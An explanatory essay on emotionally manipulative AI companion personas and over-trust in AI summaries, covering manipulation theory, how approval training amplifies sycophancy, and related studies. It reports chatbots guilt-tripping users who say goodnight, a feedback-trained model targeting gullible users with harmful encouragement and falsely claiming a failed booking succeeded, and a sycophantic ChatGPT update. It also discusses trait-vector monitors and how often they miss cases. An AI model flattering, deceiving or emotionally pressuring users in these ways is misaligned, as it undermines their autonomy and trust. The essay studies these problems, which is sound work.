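# Emotionally manipulative AI personas and over-trust in AI summaries: how each can weaken a user's autonomy

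## User autonomy, manipulation and over-trust

User autonomy is a person's ability to form their own beliefs and values and to act on them. Chatbots that run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, can weaken it in two ways. First, every chatbot presents a persona, meaning a character with a name, a tone, a stance towards the user and perhaps some stated feelings, and that persona can influence the user's emotions. Second, a model can condense a long document into a short AI summary, which a busy reader may accept without looking at the source.

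A companion chatbot is a product that a company offers as a friend or partner rather than as a tool. Suppose a woman chatting with one late in the evening types that she is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it will be so lonely without her and asks whether she really has to go already. She feels a little guilty and stays for another half hour. Such a reply is plausible. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies to farewell messages from six companion apps, and the manipulative tactics it lists include replies implying that the user's departure hurts the chatbot.

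For example, a manager misses a meeting and reads the AI notes, which summarise it. In the meeting, the finance director agreed to a new supplier on condition that the lawyers first approve the data clause. The notes contain the line "Finance approved the new supplier". The manager signs the contract that afternoon without the lawyers' approval, though nobody wanted him to skip that step.

Quite possibly, no person chose the words in either case. Developers train a model on a very large body of human text, then adjust it using people's reactions to its output. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that human text contains manipulative behaviour for a model to imitate, and that training on approval, clicks or watch time can reward manipulation that no designer asked for. The company that runs the product then writes instructions, called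 a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's messages. These can set the persona's name, backstory and manner. Even a short instruction can have a large effect. For its simulated users, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* used a system prompt that told a GPT model to act as a human chatting with an AI companion.

A model generates a summary the same way. The software gives it the transcript with a request to condense it, and the model writes new text one small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. No step in this basic procedure checks whether every condition in the transcript appears in the summary. Any summary has to leave most things out, but the manager's notes left out the half-sentence that mattered, and the remaining half reads perfectly well without it.

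### What autonomy consists of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as self-rule, the ability to choose goals that fit one's own values and to guide one's actions by them. Autonomy involves authenticity, which means having values and motives that are one's own and not the result of manipulation or deception. It also involves agency, which is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both.

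The woman at bedtime loses mainly authenticity. She had decided to sleep, but the reply gave her a motive to stay up that she would probably disown in the morning. Her self-regulation also suffers a little, but her agency is largely intact because she could close the app at any moment. The manager still has all his own goals. He wants a good supplier and a contract that the lawyers have read, but he lacks understanding. This first weakens his competence, and then his agency, because he does something he would not have chosen to do.

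These assignments are rough, and other people might make them differently. Bengio and colleagues concede that there is no agreed definition of autonomy in interactions between humans and AI, which is one reason the effects are so hard to measure.

### Manipulation, persuasion and pressure

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes persuasion as offering reasons that the other person can evaluate, and coercion as restricting their options until only one is rational. Both are done openly. A chatbot that answered the woman's goodnight by mentioning that the story they were writing was ten minutes from its end would be persuading her. An app that threatened to delete her saved conversations unless she stayed would be close to coercing her. The plea neither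 gives her a reason to evaluate nor restricts her options.

Their own view is that manipulation is hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it.

The pleading chatbot is a difficult case for this view because its plea is openly visible. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) raises the general objection that people commonly count nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as manipulation, though these are hard to miss. In reply, Susser and colleagues say they suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a covert one that failed to stay hidden, and that once the target sees it, it becomes one more consideration for her to weigh. On this account, the chatbot manipulates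 the woman only if she does not see what the reply is doing. It follows, oddly, that the chatbot does not manipulate a regular user who knows the app does this every night but stays anyway.

Manipulation may require a hidden purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of this view in which a manipulator projects intentions that differ from the real ones or keeps the real ones deniable. An AI persona's plea for the user to stay expresses loneliness, while the company may simply want longer sessions. This view explains the case better, but only for users who have not worked out the business model.

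A ride-hailing app offers a close parallel without a persona. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how Uber drivers who tried to log out could receive the message "Are you sure you want to go offline?" along with news of high demand, or a note that they were $10 short of an arbitrary earnings figure. Drivers can see the whole message but may not notice that it plays on people's preoccupation with reaching goals. The paper says only that some of these strategies may verge on manipulation.

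The philosopher Robert Noggle starts instead with the state in which the target ends up. In a 1996 paper, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines in detail, he compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person believes she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to whatever is most important in the situation. A manipulator deliberately moves a lever away from its ideal setting. The plea fits this account easily, whether or not the woman has spotted the trick. Assuming that the software feels nothing, nobody is lonely when she goes to bed, so her guilt does not suit the situation.

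People disagree about which emotions are appropriate, so Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own standards of what is ideal, much as we judge whether someone is lying by what he himself believes. Sincere influence therefore never counts as manipulation, however wrong-headed it is. Werner thinks this excuses too many people. He imagines Egon, who is convinced that the ideal state of everybody else is whatever serves Egon. On Noggle's account, Egon never manipulates anyone, even when he deceives people and plays on their feelings.

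This test works even worse for a chatbot. If the chatbot has no view about what the user ought to feel, there is nothing to compare the user's guilt with. If we treat its training objective as its view, and that objective rewards long conversations, the chatbot is in the same position as Egon. Some philosophers avoid the problem by asking whether the induced belief or emotion is in fact faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. This version seems better for software, but it requires someone to decide which emotions are fitting, which is easy enough for guilt about a lonely program and much harder for, say, anger at an ex-husband.

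Another tradition treats at least some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a friend threatens to sulk. This account can explain why a user rolls her eyes but stays, since she is avoiding a small unpleasantness. Noggle has since tried to bring pressure into his own theory. His 2025 "Mistake Account" defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and he counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake, along with having a false belief. That fits a user who stays even though she knows she should be asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the account will convince people.

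Emotional appeals are not manipulative in themselves. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell the smoker nothing new, and much ordinary moral argument asks people to imagine how they would feel if they were treated the same way. A husband who tells his wife he will miss her while she travels is appealing to her feelings honestly if it is true and he doesn't press the point. A chatbot can do something similar by reminding a user who wants to skip her sister's wedding how hurt her sister would be. That reminder concerns a real person's feelings, whereas the plea at bedtime asks for sympathy with a feeling that nobody has.

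### Can software manipulate without intending to?

Philosophers developed these accounts with human manipulators in mind, and Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different notifications and screen layouts and keeps those that hold people's attention. It could well end up with a set that everybody would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One could say that the algorithm isn't manipulative because it has no intentions, or that manipulation doesn't require intention. According to the encyclopedia, many readers will probably dislike both answers.

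Some philosophers take a position in between, allowing that software manipulates in a looser sense of the word. Michael Klenk defines manipulation by a kind of indifference, in which the manipulator does not care whether the method reveals any real reason to the target. Others could trace the fault to a designer who took too little care. Thinking about humans had already moved this way. Marcia Baron had argued that a person manipulates someone if they aim to get them to do something and are reckless about the means.

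Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that such a system has an inner life, and they insist that designers remain responsible. Separating incentive from intent is useful because a system can have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it, for lack of data or training, and can also produce a manipulative sentence by chance.

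Under one formal definition they review, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Instead of making the plea, the chatbot could have replied with a plain goodnight, and the next message shows whether the user stayed. Whether her staying benefits the system depends on how the company trained it. Foresight is the hard condition to establish, because any picture of the world a language model has is implicit and difficult to inspect.

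Lawyers may not need to settle this. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that one can find both the incentive and the intention in the designer, using evidence such as the app's stated purpose. It quotes marketing that promises users "an actual emotional connection". The AI itself would generally fail criminal law's test for a guilty mind. The article notes, though, that things get more complicated once a system acts independently of its designer.

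The most workable definition of manipulation for chatbots probably doesn't depend on the speaker's state of mind. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, often by hidden means or by exploiting a weakness. The plea meets this definition regardless of who is to blame for it.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation in this sense always reduces its target's autonomy, even when the manipulator means well, because it damages the process of deciding rather than the outcome. The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees. She argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that much of valuable human life, especially courtship, involves influence of this kind. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, which takes the article by Susser and colleagues as its main example, makes the more practical objection that showing that manipulative technology leads to a loss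 of autonomy requires testing. This seems right, because a manipulative plea may do no harm if every user ignores it, and a definition can't tell us how many users give in.

### Over-trust with no manipulator

No one played on the manager's feelings or gained from keeping the lawyers out. He still acted on a belief he would have dropped at once if he had read the transcript, and theories of manipulation explain little about his case.

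Chatbots can influence opinions in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the model suggested. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence from real use, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. The researchers found severe forms of what they call disempowerment potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with substantially higher rates in personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle. Some of the cases they describe involve manipulation through flattery, but they also found chatbots scripting entire personal messages on value-laden matters, which users then appeared to send verbatim. A man who sends his brother a machine-written apology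 word for word has not been tricked, but he has let the chatbot decide what he is sorry for.

The conversations record what a chatbot wrote but give only limited evidence of what the person did afterwards, so they can show only the potential for disempowerment. Users also gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more of this potential, so user satisfaction may be a poor warning sign.

A person can leave some beliefs unchecked and still be autonomous. People constantly defer to sources such as doctors and railway timetables, and anyone who insisted on verifying everything would have little time for her own goals. Susser and colleagues require that a person could in principle reflect on her motives and endorse them, but not that she do so for every decision. Choosing a good source and relying on it can meet this standard. The manager's reliance on the notes would be consistent with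 his autonomy if he had grounds for thinking that notes of this kind keep conditions in, if a mistake would do little harm, or if he knew when to open the transcript. It would not be if he never thought about the matter and would be alarmed to learn the error rate.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, compare relying on language models with relying on calculators. Losing some speed at mental arithmetic is not very worrying, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. People use language models for a much broader range of things, and the models are not yet reliably correct across that range. People can also under-rely on a system by ignoring it when it is right, and somebody who rereads every transcript in full gains nothing from the notes.

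Even when an AI is reliable, a person may have reason to do a task themselves. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better, and feels this more strongly about his career. The same preference probably applies to writing an apology to one's brother, but not to summarizing a supplier meeting.

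### The vocabulary of over-trust

Researchers studied over-trust in automatic systems long before chatbots existed, and the terms they settled on carry over fairly well.

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than other available evidence. For example, a man leaves his umbrella at home because his weather app shows sunshine, although the sky outside is black. Automation complacency means watching an automated system less closely than its failures require, as when a driver starts glancing at her phone on the motorway because her car has kept itself in lane for months without trouble. Psychologists have run experiments on this for decades, mostly with machines that are nearly always right.

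Two kinds of error can result. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as sending a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as following the satnav into a closed street. Bengio and colleagues report both kinds in aviation and task monitoring. Users may follow bad advice because they overlook the signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

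Over-reliance is accepting a wrong AI output when checking it, or using one's own judgement, would have given a better result. For example, a home cook asks a chatbot to double a recipe and adds a tablespoon of salt instead of two teaspoons, a mistake she could have caught by looking at the original. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not an attitude. A person can distrust a system and still rely on it, perhaps to save time, so a survey about trust may not reveal who is over-relying. They also distinguish over-reliance from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning. The cook's single mistake is over-reliance, whereas a manager who stops following meetings because the AI notes will arrive anyway is moving towards overdependence.

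The two kinds of error are often harder to tell apart with a summary than with an alarm, which either fails to sound or sounds wrongly. The manager missed the lawyers' condition because the notes left it out (an omission error), and he signed because the notes recorded an approval (a commission error). Both errors came from the same five-word line. Nothing in that line would have looked wrong to him, so he would have had to go back to the transcript to find the problem.

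## How training and product design produce a manipulative persona

A chatbot may plead with its user to keep talking at bedtime because a developer wrote the character that way, because training favoured replies that people liked, or because the company earns more when conversations last longer. These causes often act together, and someone reading a transcript can seldom tell which were involved.

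### Characters written on purpose

The most direct way to make a persona manipulative is to write it into the system prompt. In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI released animated companions for its chatbot Grok to paying SuperGrok subscribers. One of them, Ani, is an anime-style romantic partner. *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, an article in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, quotes xAI's instructions as calling her "codependent" and reports that her behaviour becomes more sexually explicit after a certain level of engagement.

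Ani's full prompt is harder to verify. On 14 July 2025 an X user posted what they claimed were her instructions, including a line that makes her the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend". Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* reports this only as a claim. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* confirms that Grok's website was exposing persona prompts, including Ani's, but the passage it quotes is from a different character, a conspiracy theorist. That character is told to "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate". It is therefore fairly safe to say that xAI wrote Ani as a codependent character, but the exact wording of her prompt is less certain.

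A prompt for a codependent girlfriend can lead the model to guilt-trip users who say goodbye, even if the prompt doesn't mention guilt or goodbyes. In the fiction and chat logs the model learned from, such a character probably gets upset when her partner says "I'm going to bed."

The effect of a written personality varies considerably between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with characters that differed in agreeableness. It measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate. Agreeable characters were notably more sycophantic in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the difference was smaller in Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. Some models were less sycophantic with an explicit persona than with a generic prompt.

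In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the more sycophantic personas gave less accurate answers under conversational pressure, though their general knowledge was about the same. The baseline assistant had no persona instructions but still agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% to 79.9% of the time, so that much agreement must come from something other than the system prompt.

### Learning from approval

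After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further. They first train it to imitate example replies they have selected, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then train it towards replies that people prefer, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

People can't rate every reply, so developers train a preference model on a sample of their choices. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and the preference model learns to give each reply a score that predicts these picks. In the standard version, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, the chance that reply A beats reply B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

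P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead for A gives a figure close to 100%.

Suppose a user says goodnight and the chatbot can give only a clinging reply ("I'll be so lonely, do you have to go?") or a plain goodnight. If raters pick the clinging reply 60% of the time, perhaps because it seems affectionate, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the gap between the two replies' scores is ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

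Training now adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. Developers subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, because otherwise the chatbot could drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Let q be the share of clinging replies before training, p the share afterwards, and λ the weight of the penalty. Apart from a constant, training maximises

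p × gap − λ × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + gap/λ

Training multiplies the odds of the clinging reply by e^(gap/λ). With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the multiplier is e^4.05, or about 58, which is the raters' odds of 1.5 raised to the tenth power. If the original model gave the clinging reply to 10% of goodnights (odds of 1 to 9), the trained model gives it to about 86.5% of them, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

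The result depends heavily on both the raters and the penalty. Every row below starts from 10%.

| Raters who prefer the clinging reply | Penalty weight | Odds multiplied by | Clinging replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 58 | 86.5% |
| 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.2% |

When 60% of raters prefer the plain goodnight, the same training almost eliminates the plea. Training on approval exaggerates the raters' preference, whichever response they favor.

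These numbers apply when the preference model reproduces the raters' choices exactly and training reaches the mathematical optimum. Real algorithms only approximate that optimum. A real chatbot also has countless possible replies, and its preference model can only estimate how people would judge most of them.

Some systems skip this kind of training and instead generate several drafts, then send the one the preference model scores highest. In the two-reply example, the model scores any clinging draft above any plain one. If each draft has a 10% chance of being clinging, a system that generates ten drafts sends a clinging reply 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). That rate would be the same if 51% of raters, rather than 60%, had preferred the clinging reply.

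For the realistic case of many possible replies, Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases an unwanted behaviour exactly when, among the original model's replies, the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(score/λ), where a larger λ means gentler training. With gentle training, the behaviour increases if replies that show it score higher on average than replies that don't. With heavy training, a few very high-scoring replies can determine the result, so a handful of charming pleas could push a chatbot towards pleading even if raters found most pleas creepy. Training can't amplify pleading in a model that never pleads. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, preference models commonly scored agreement above correction, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

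Approval training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). After supervised fine-tuning and before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating people whom others judged to be in the wrong, OLMo 3's score rose from 52.9% to 83.9% by the end of supervised fine-tuning and then only to 87.9%.

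The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In the theory, preference training can lower sycophancy as well as raise it, and a model that already agrees most of the time has little room to agree more. But Yang and colleagues' findings do weaken the common explanation that users' vanity is to blame, since developers choose the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Their models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they measured agreement and validation, not emotional pleas. Approval training seems to amplify, sometimes strongly, habits the model learned in earlier stages of training.

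### Feedback from the users themselves

A paid rater usually judges replies to someone else's message, and the model has no information about the rater, whereas users judge replies to their own messages, which contain many clues about who they are.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round, training made replies rated thumbs-up more likely and those rated thumbs-down less likely, and the updated model then talked with new simulated users.

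The experiments covered therapy-style chats, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging users who felt tempted by drugs or violence. In the booking chats, the booking tool failed but the simulated user couldn't see this, and the model learned to claim the booking had gone through. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.

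Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use. So for the therapy chats, Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The background text for these users hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the text for everyone else described an independent person. The trained model gave the gameable users harmful encouragement and the other 98% appropriate advice. The result held even when the background text no longer described anyone as gullible.

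This pattern is hard to catch. With 2% gameable users, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to stop the harmful replies in therapy chats. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking chats the trained model stopped falsely claiming success and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

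The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in the risky-advice setting is unrealistic and argue only that a small minority of users might plausibly rate replies this way. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't peculiar to one model. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human annotators' ratings came to mislead those annotators about whether answers were correct. Repeating the full study with real users would be expensive, and deliberately exposing vulnerable people to such a model would be hard to justify.

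Five months later, an update to ChatGPT served as a rough, unplanned field test. OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

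The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's checks before the launch had mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, where different users get different versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reaction, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

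The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem. It compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had been trained partly on those same kinds of ratings. A model that had become better at pleasing people would probably do well on such a test.

The episode offers at most suggestive support for the experimental findings of Williams and colleagues. Feedback from real users accompanied a shift towards pleasing them, and the ordinary tests missed it. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of how much each one contributed. Its account also doesn't mention any targeting of susceptible users.

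### Training a model to sound warm

A company can also train a model to use a particular tone without collecting feedback from anyone, by having it imitate replies written in that tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied what else changes when a developer does this. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

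The models answered questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions made more errors on all four. In the abstract, the rise is 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average in the paper's regression is 7.43 points, ranging from 4.9 for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The larger figures presumably come from particular models and conditions. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, so even the average is a substantial rise. In Oxford's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote "up to 30% less accurate", which differs from 30 percentage points. For example, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% is a drop of 30 percentage points, or a third.

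Some questions came with a sentence about the user's feelings or relationship to the chatbot. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users added a wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. The warm models were therefore least reliable with sad or mistaken users, who most need accurate answers.

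Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but the average effect was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Using the system prompt to ask a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

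The most important control trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a blunt, neutral ("cold") style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, causes the additional errors. The earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), ran this control on only two models. The published version added GPT-4o and has a more cautious title.

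A cold style's directness might itself improve accuracy, though, and so hide damage done by the training data. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rebuilding the data set on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and training three models on the original replies with no change of tone. Performance still fell, often at least as much as with warm replies. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 points on the test of common falsehoods with either version. On school mathematics it lost 14 points with the unchanged replies and gained 2 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, chatty conversations and short factual questions.

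They also trained models on a smaller set of examples matched to the test subjects, and most of the damage disappeared. But being warm all the time still lowered scores on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama lost 23 points when every reply was warm and 8 when the tone suited the subject, with warmth reserved for emotional support. Qwen3-8B lost 9 points with uniform warmth and gained 20 with the varied tone.

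This reply casts doubt on the size of the warmth effect, because some of the added errors may come from the conversations used for training. It doesn't refute the sadness result, since a general loss of ability would not obviously affect sad users more than angry ones. A chatbot that comforts people who are upset and is direct about facts would probably avoid much of the problem, but many companies sell companion products that are warm at all times.

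### Detecting a change of character

A developer who tested a warm model only on standard knowledge questions might notice nothing wrong. Persona vectors offer another kind of check, using the model's internal activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces to represent the text as the model processes it. Researchers have found that many character traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers.

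*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which builds on a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, extracts such directions for 53 traits. To do this for clinginess, a developer would tell the model to act clingy and collect its replies, then do the same with an instruction to be relaxed about goodbyes. The developer averages the activations over each set and subtracts:

persona vector = average over clingy replies − average over relaxed replies

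After an update, the developer can run the old and new models on the same messages and measure how far each model's activations lie along this vector. If the new model's activations lie further along it, the model has probably become clingier, even if no tester has yet seen a plea. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this kind of monitoring and a way to adjust the trait without retraining. Adding the vector to the activations while the model is running strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

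Developers can also check training data before using it. Yang and colleagues extracted a sycophancy direction from each of their three models, confirmed that it could make the model more or less sycophantic, and then measured how strongly each training data set activated it. In all three models, the four data sets that activated it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning. They caution that strong activation suggests, but doesn't prove, that the data made the model more sycophantic.

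Readings from trait vectors can be hard to interpret. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of training a model on the same seven false facts. The sycophancy vector separated the two sets of training text on all seven facts, and the manipulativeness vector on only three. Yet sycophancy was also the hardest trait to interpret as a clean sign of the bad behaviour under study. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a single vector for "evil" as an alarm during training. Two versions missed 14.7% and 16.6% of the dangerous cases, with false alarms on 8.4% of the harmless ones, and no version matched a monitor that combined seven traits. A developer would have to think of monitoring for clinginess, and a vector for it would need its own tests.

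### What companies earn from long conversations

Rewarding time spent is different from rewarding approval. A user might give the bedtime plea a thumbs-down but still stay for half an hour, and a company that measures time spent would count that as a success.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) finds that AI companions readily encourage engagement and that their platforms are developing ways to make money from it. For example, users described limits on dialogue, which give them an emotional reason to pay if a companion says something upsetting just as the free messages run out. The study calls such tactics "relationship-based" deceptive patterns. An early form is confirmshaming, in which a website words the "no" button so that declining feels like letting someone down, and a companion's whole personality can create the same feeling.

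The incentive depends on how the company charges. If it sells messages or shows advertisements, every extra minute can bring in money. Under a flat subscription, long conversations add to the company's computing costs, so it wants users to renew. That might favour a persona that builds attachment over one that keeps users up late, but attachment isn't necessarily better for them. Ani combines a subscription with behaviour that changes as engagement grows, so subscribers have to keep talking to see new behaviour.

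Companies can also train for engagement directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model optimised for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, through 15 versions in 15 months. The developers trained preference models and checked the results against what users did. The preference model favoured version 12 in 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement fell, apparently because training had optimised for the preference model's scores rather than for what users liked. The developers now recommend keeping that figure below 65%. They also report optimising for safety and for control of the character, but the 65% limit is meant to stop users losing interest, so it would not catch a version that held their attention by making them feel guilty.

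Training on user behaviour can reward more than time spent with an assistant. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports training an assistant on the behaviour of real users. The reward weighted signs of therapeutic progress alongside signs of a relationship, so that it never depended only on keeping users. A rise in distress or complaints would have stopped the experiment. The paper acknowledges that the same method would work for a company that wanted only engagement.

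### How much of it anyone intends

Ani's character is fairly plainly intentional, since somebody wrote or approved the word "codependent". That doesn't quite show an intention to manipulate, because the word only describes the character, and a subscriber may want a jealous girlfriend in the way that a reader wants a jealous character in a novel. The conspiracy theorist's prompt is milder in tone but better evidence of such an intention, because "keep the human engaged" is an instruction about what the character should get the user to do.

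OpenAI says it did not intend the behaviour of the update it withdrew, and there is little reason to doubt this, since the update embarrassed the company. But its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. They chose to add a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and released the update despite some testers' doubts. Carelessness describes this better than intention or accident. Carelessness is now a weaker excuse for any company that trains on such ratings, because the possible effects have been publicly documented since May 2025.

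The models' own explanations are weak evidence of why they manipulate users. Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, as a well-meaning paternalist might justify a deception, and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. But the researchers point out that this reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the reply, and training had rewarded the harmful replies whatever reasons came with them.

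In most companion products, the company probably intends conversations to be long, and training produces the tactics that prolong them. No one has to write the persona's pleas to stay, or even know about them. How a company responds after finding such pleas in its logs is better evidence of its intentions than the pleas themselves. OpenAI began restoring its old model four days after it started rolling out the new one. A companion company might have to give up revenue to do the same if the pleas were lengthening sessions.

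## How personas use emotion to keep users talking and to steer their choices

When a user says goodnight, a companion chatbot can reply in ways that make it harder to leave. The main study of such replies is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. A goodbye gives a company that wants longer sessions a chance to respond before the user leaves. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of real users said goodbye before leaving, and they were more likely to do so after a long conversation.

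### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish respond when a user says goodbye. A GPT model played the user, making small talk with the companion for four exchanges before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

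| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Asks questions that press the user to answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will get by staying | 16% |
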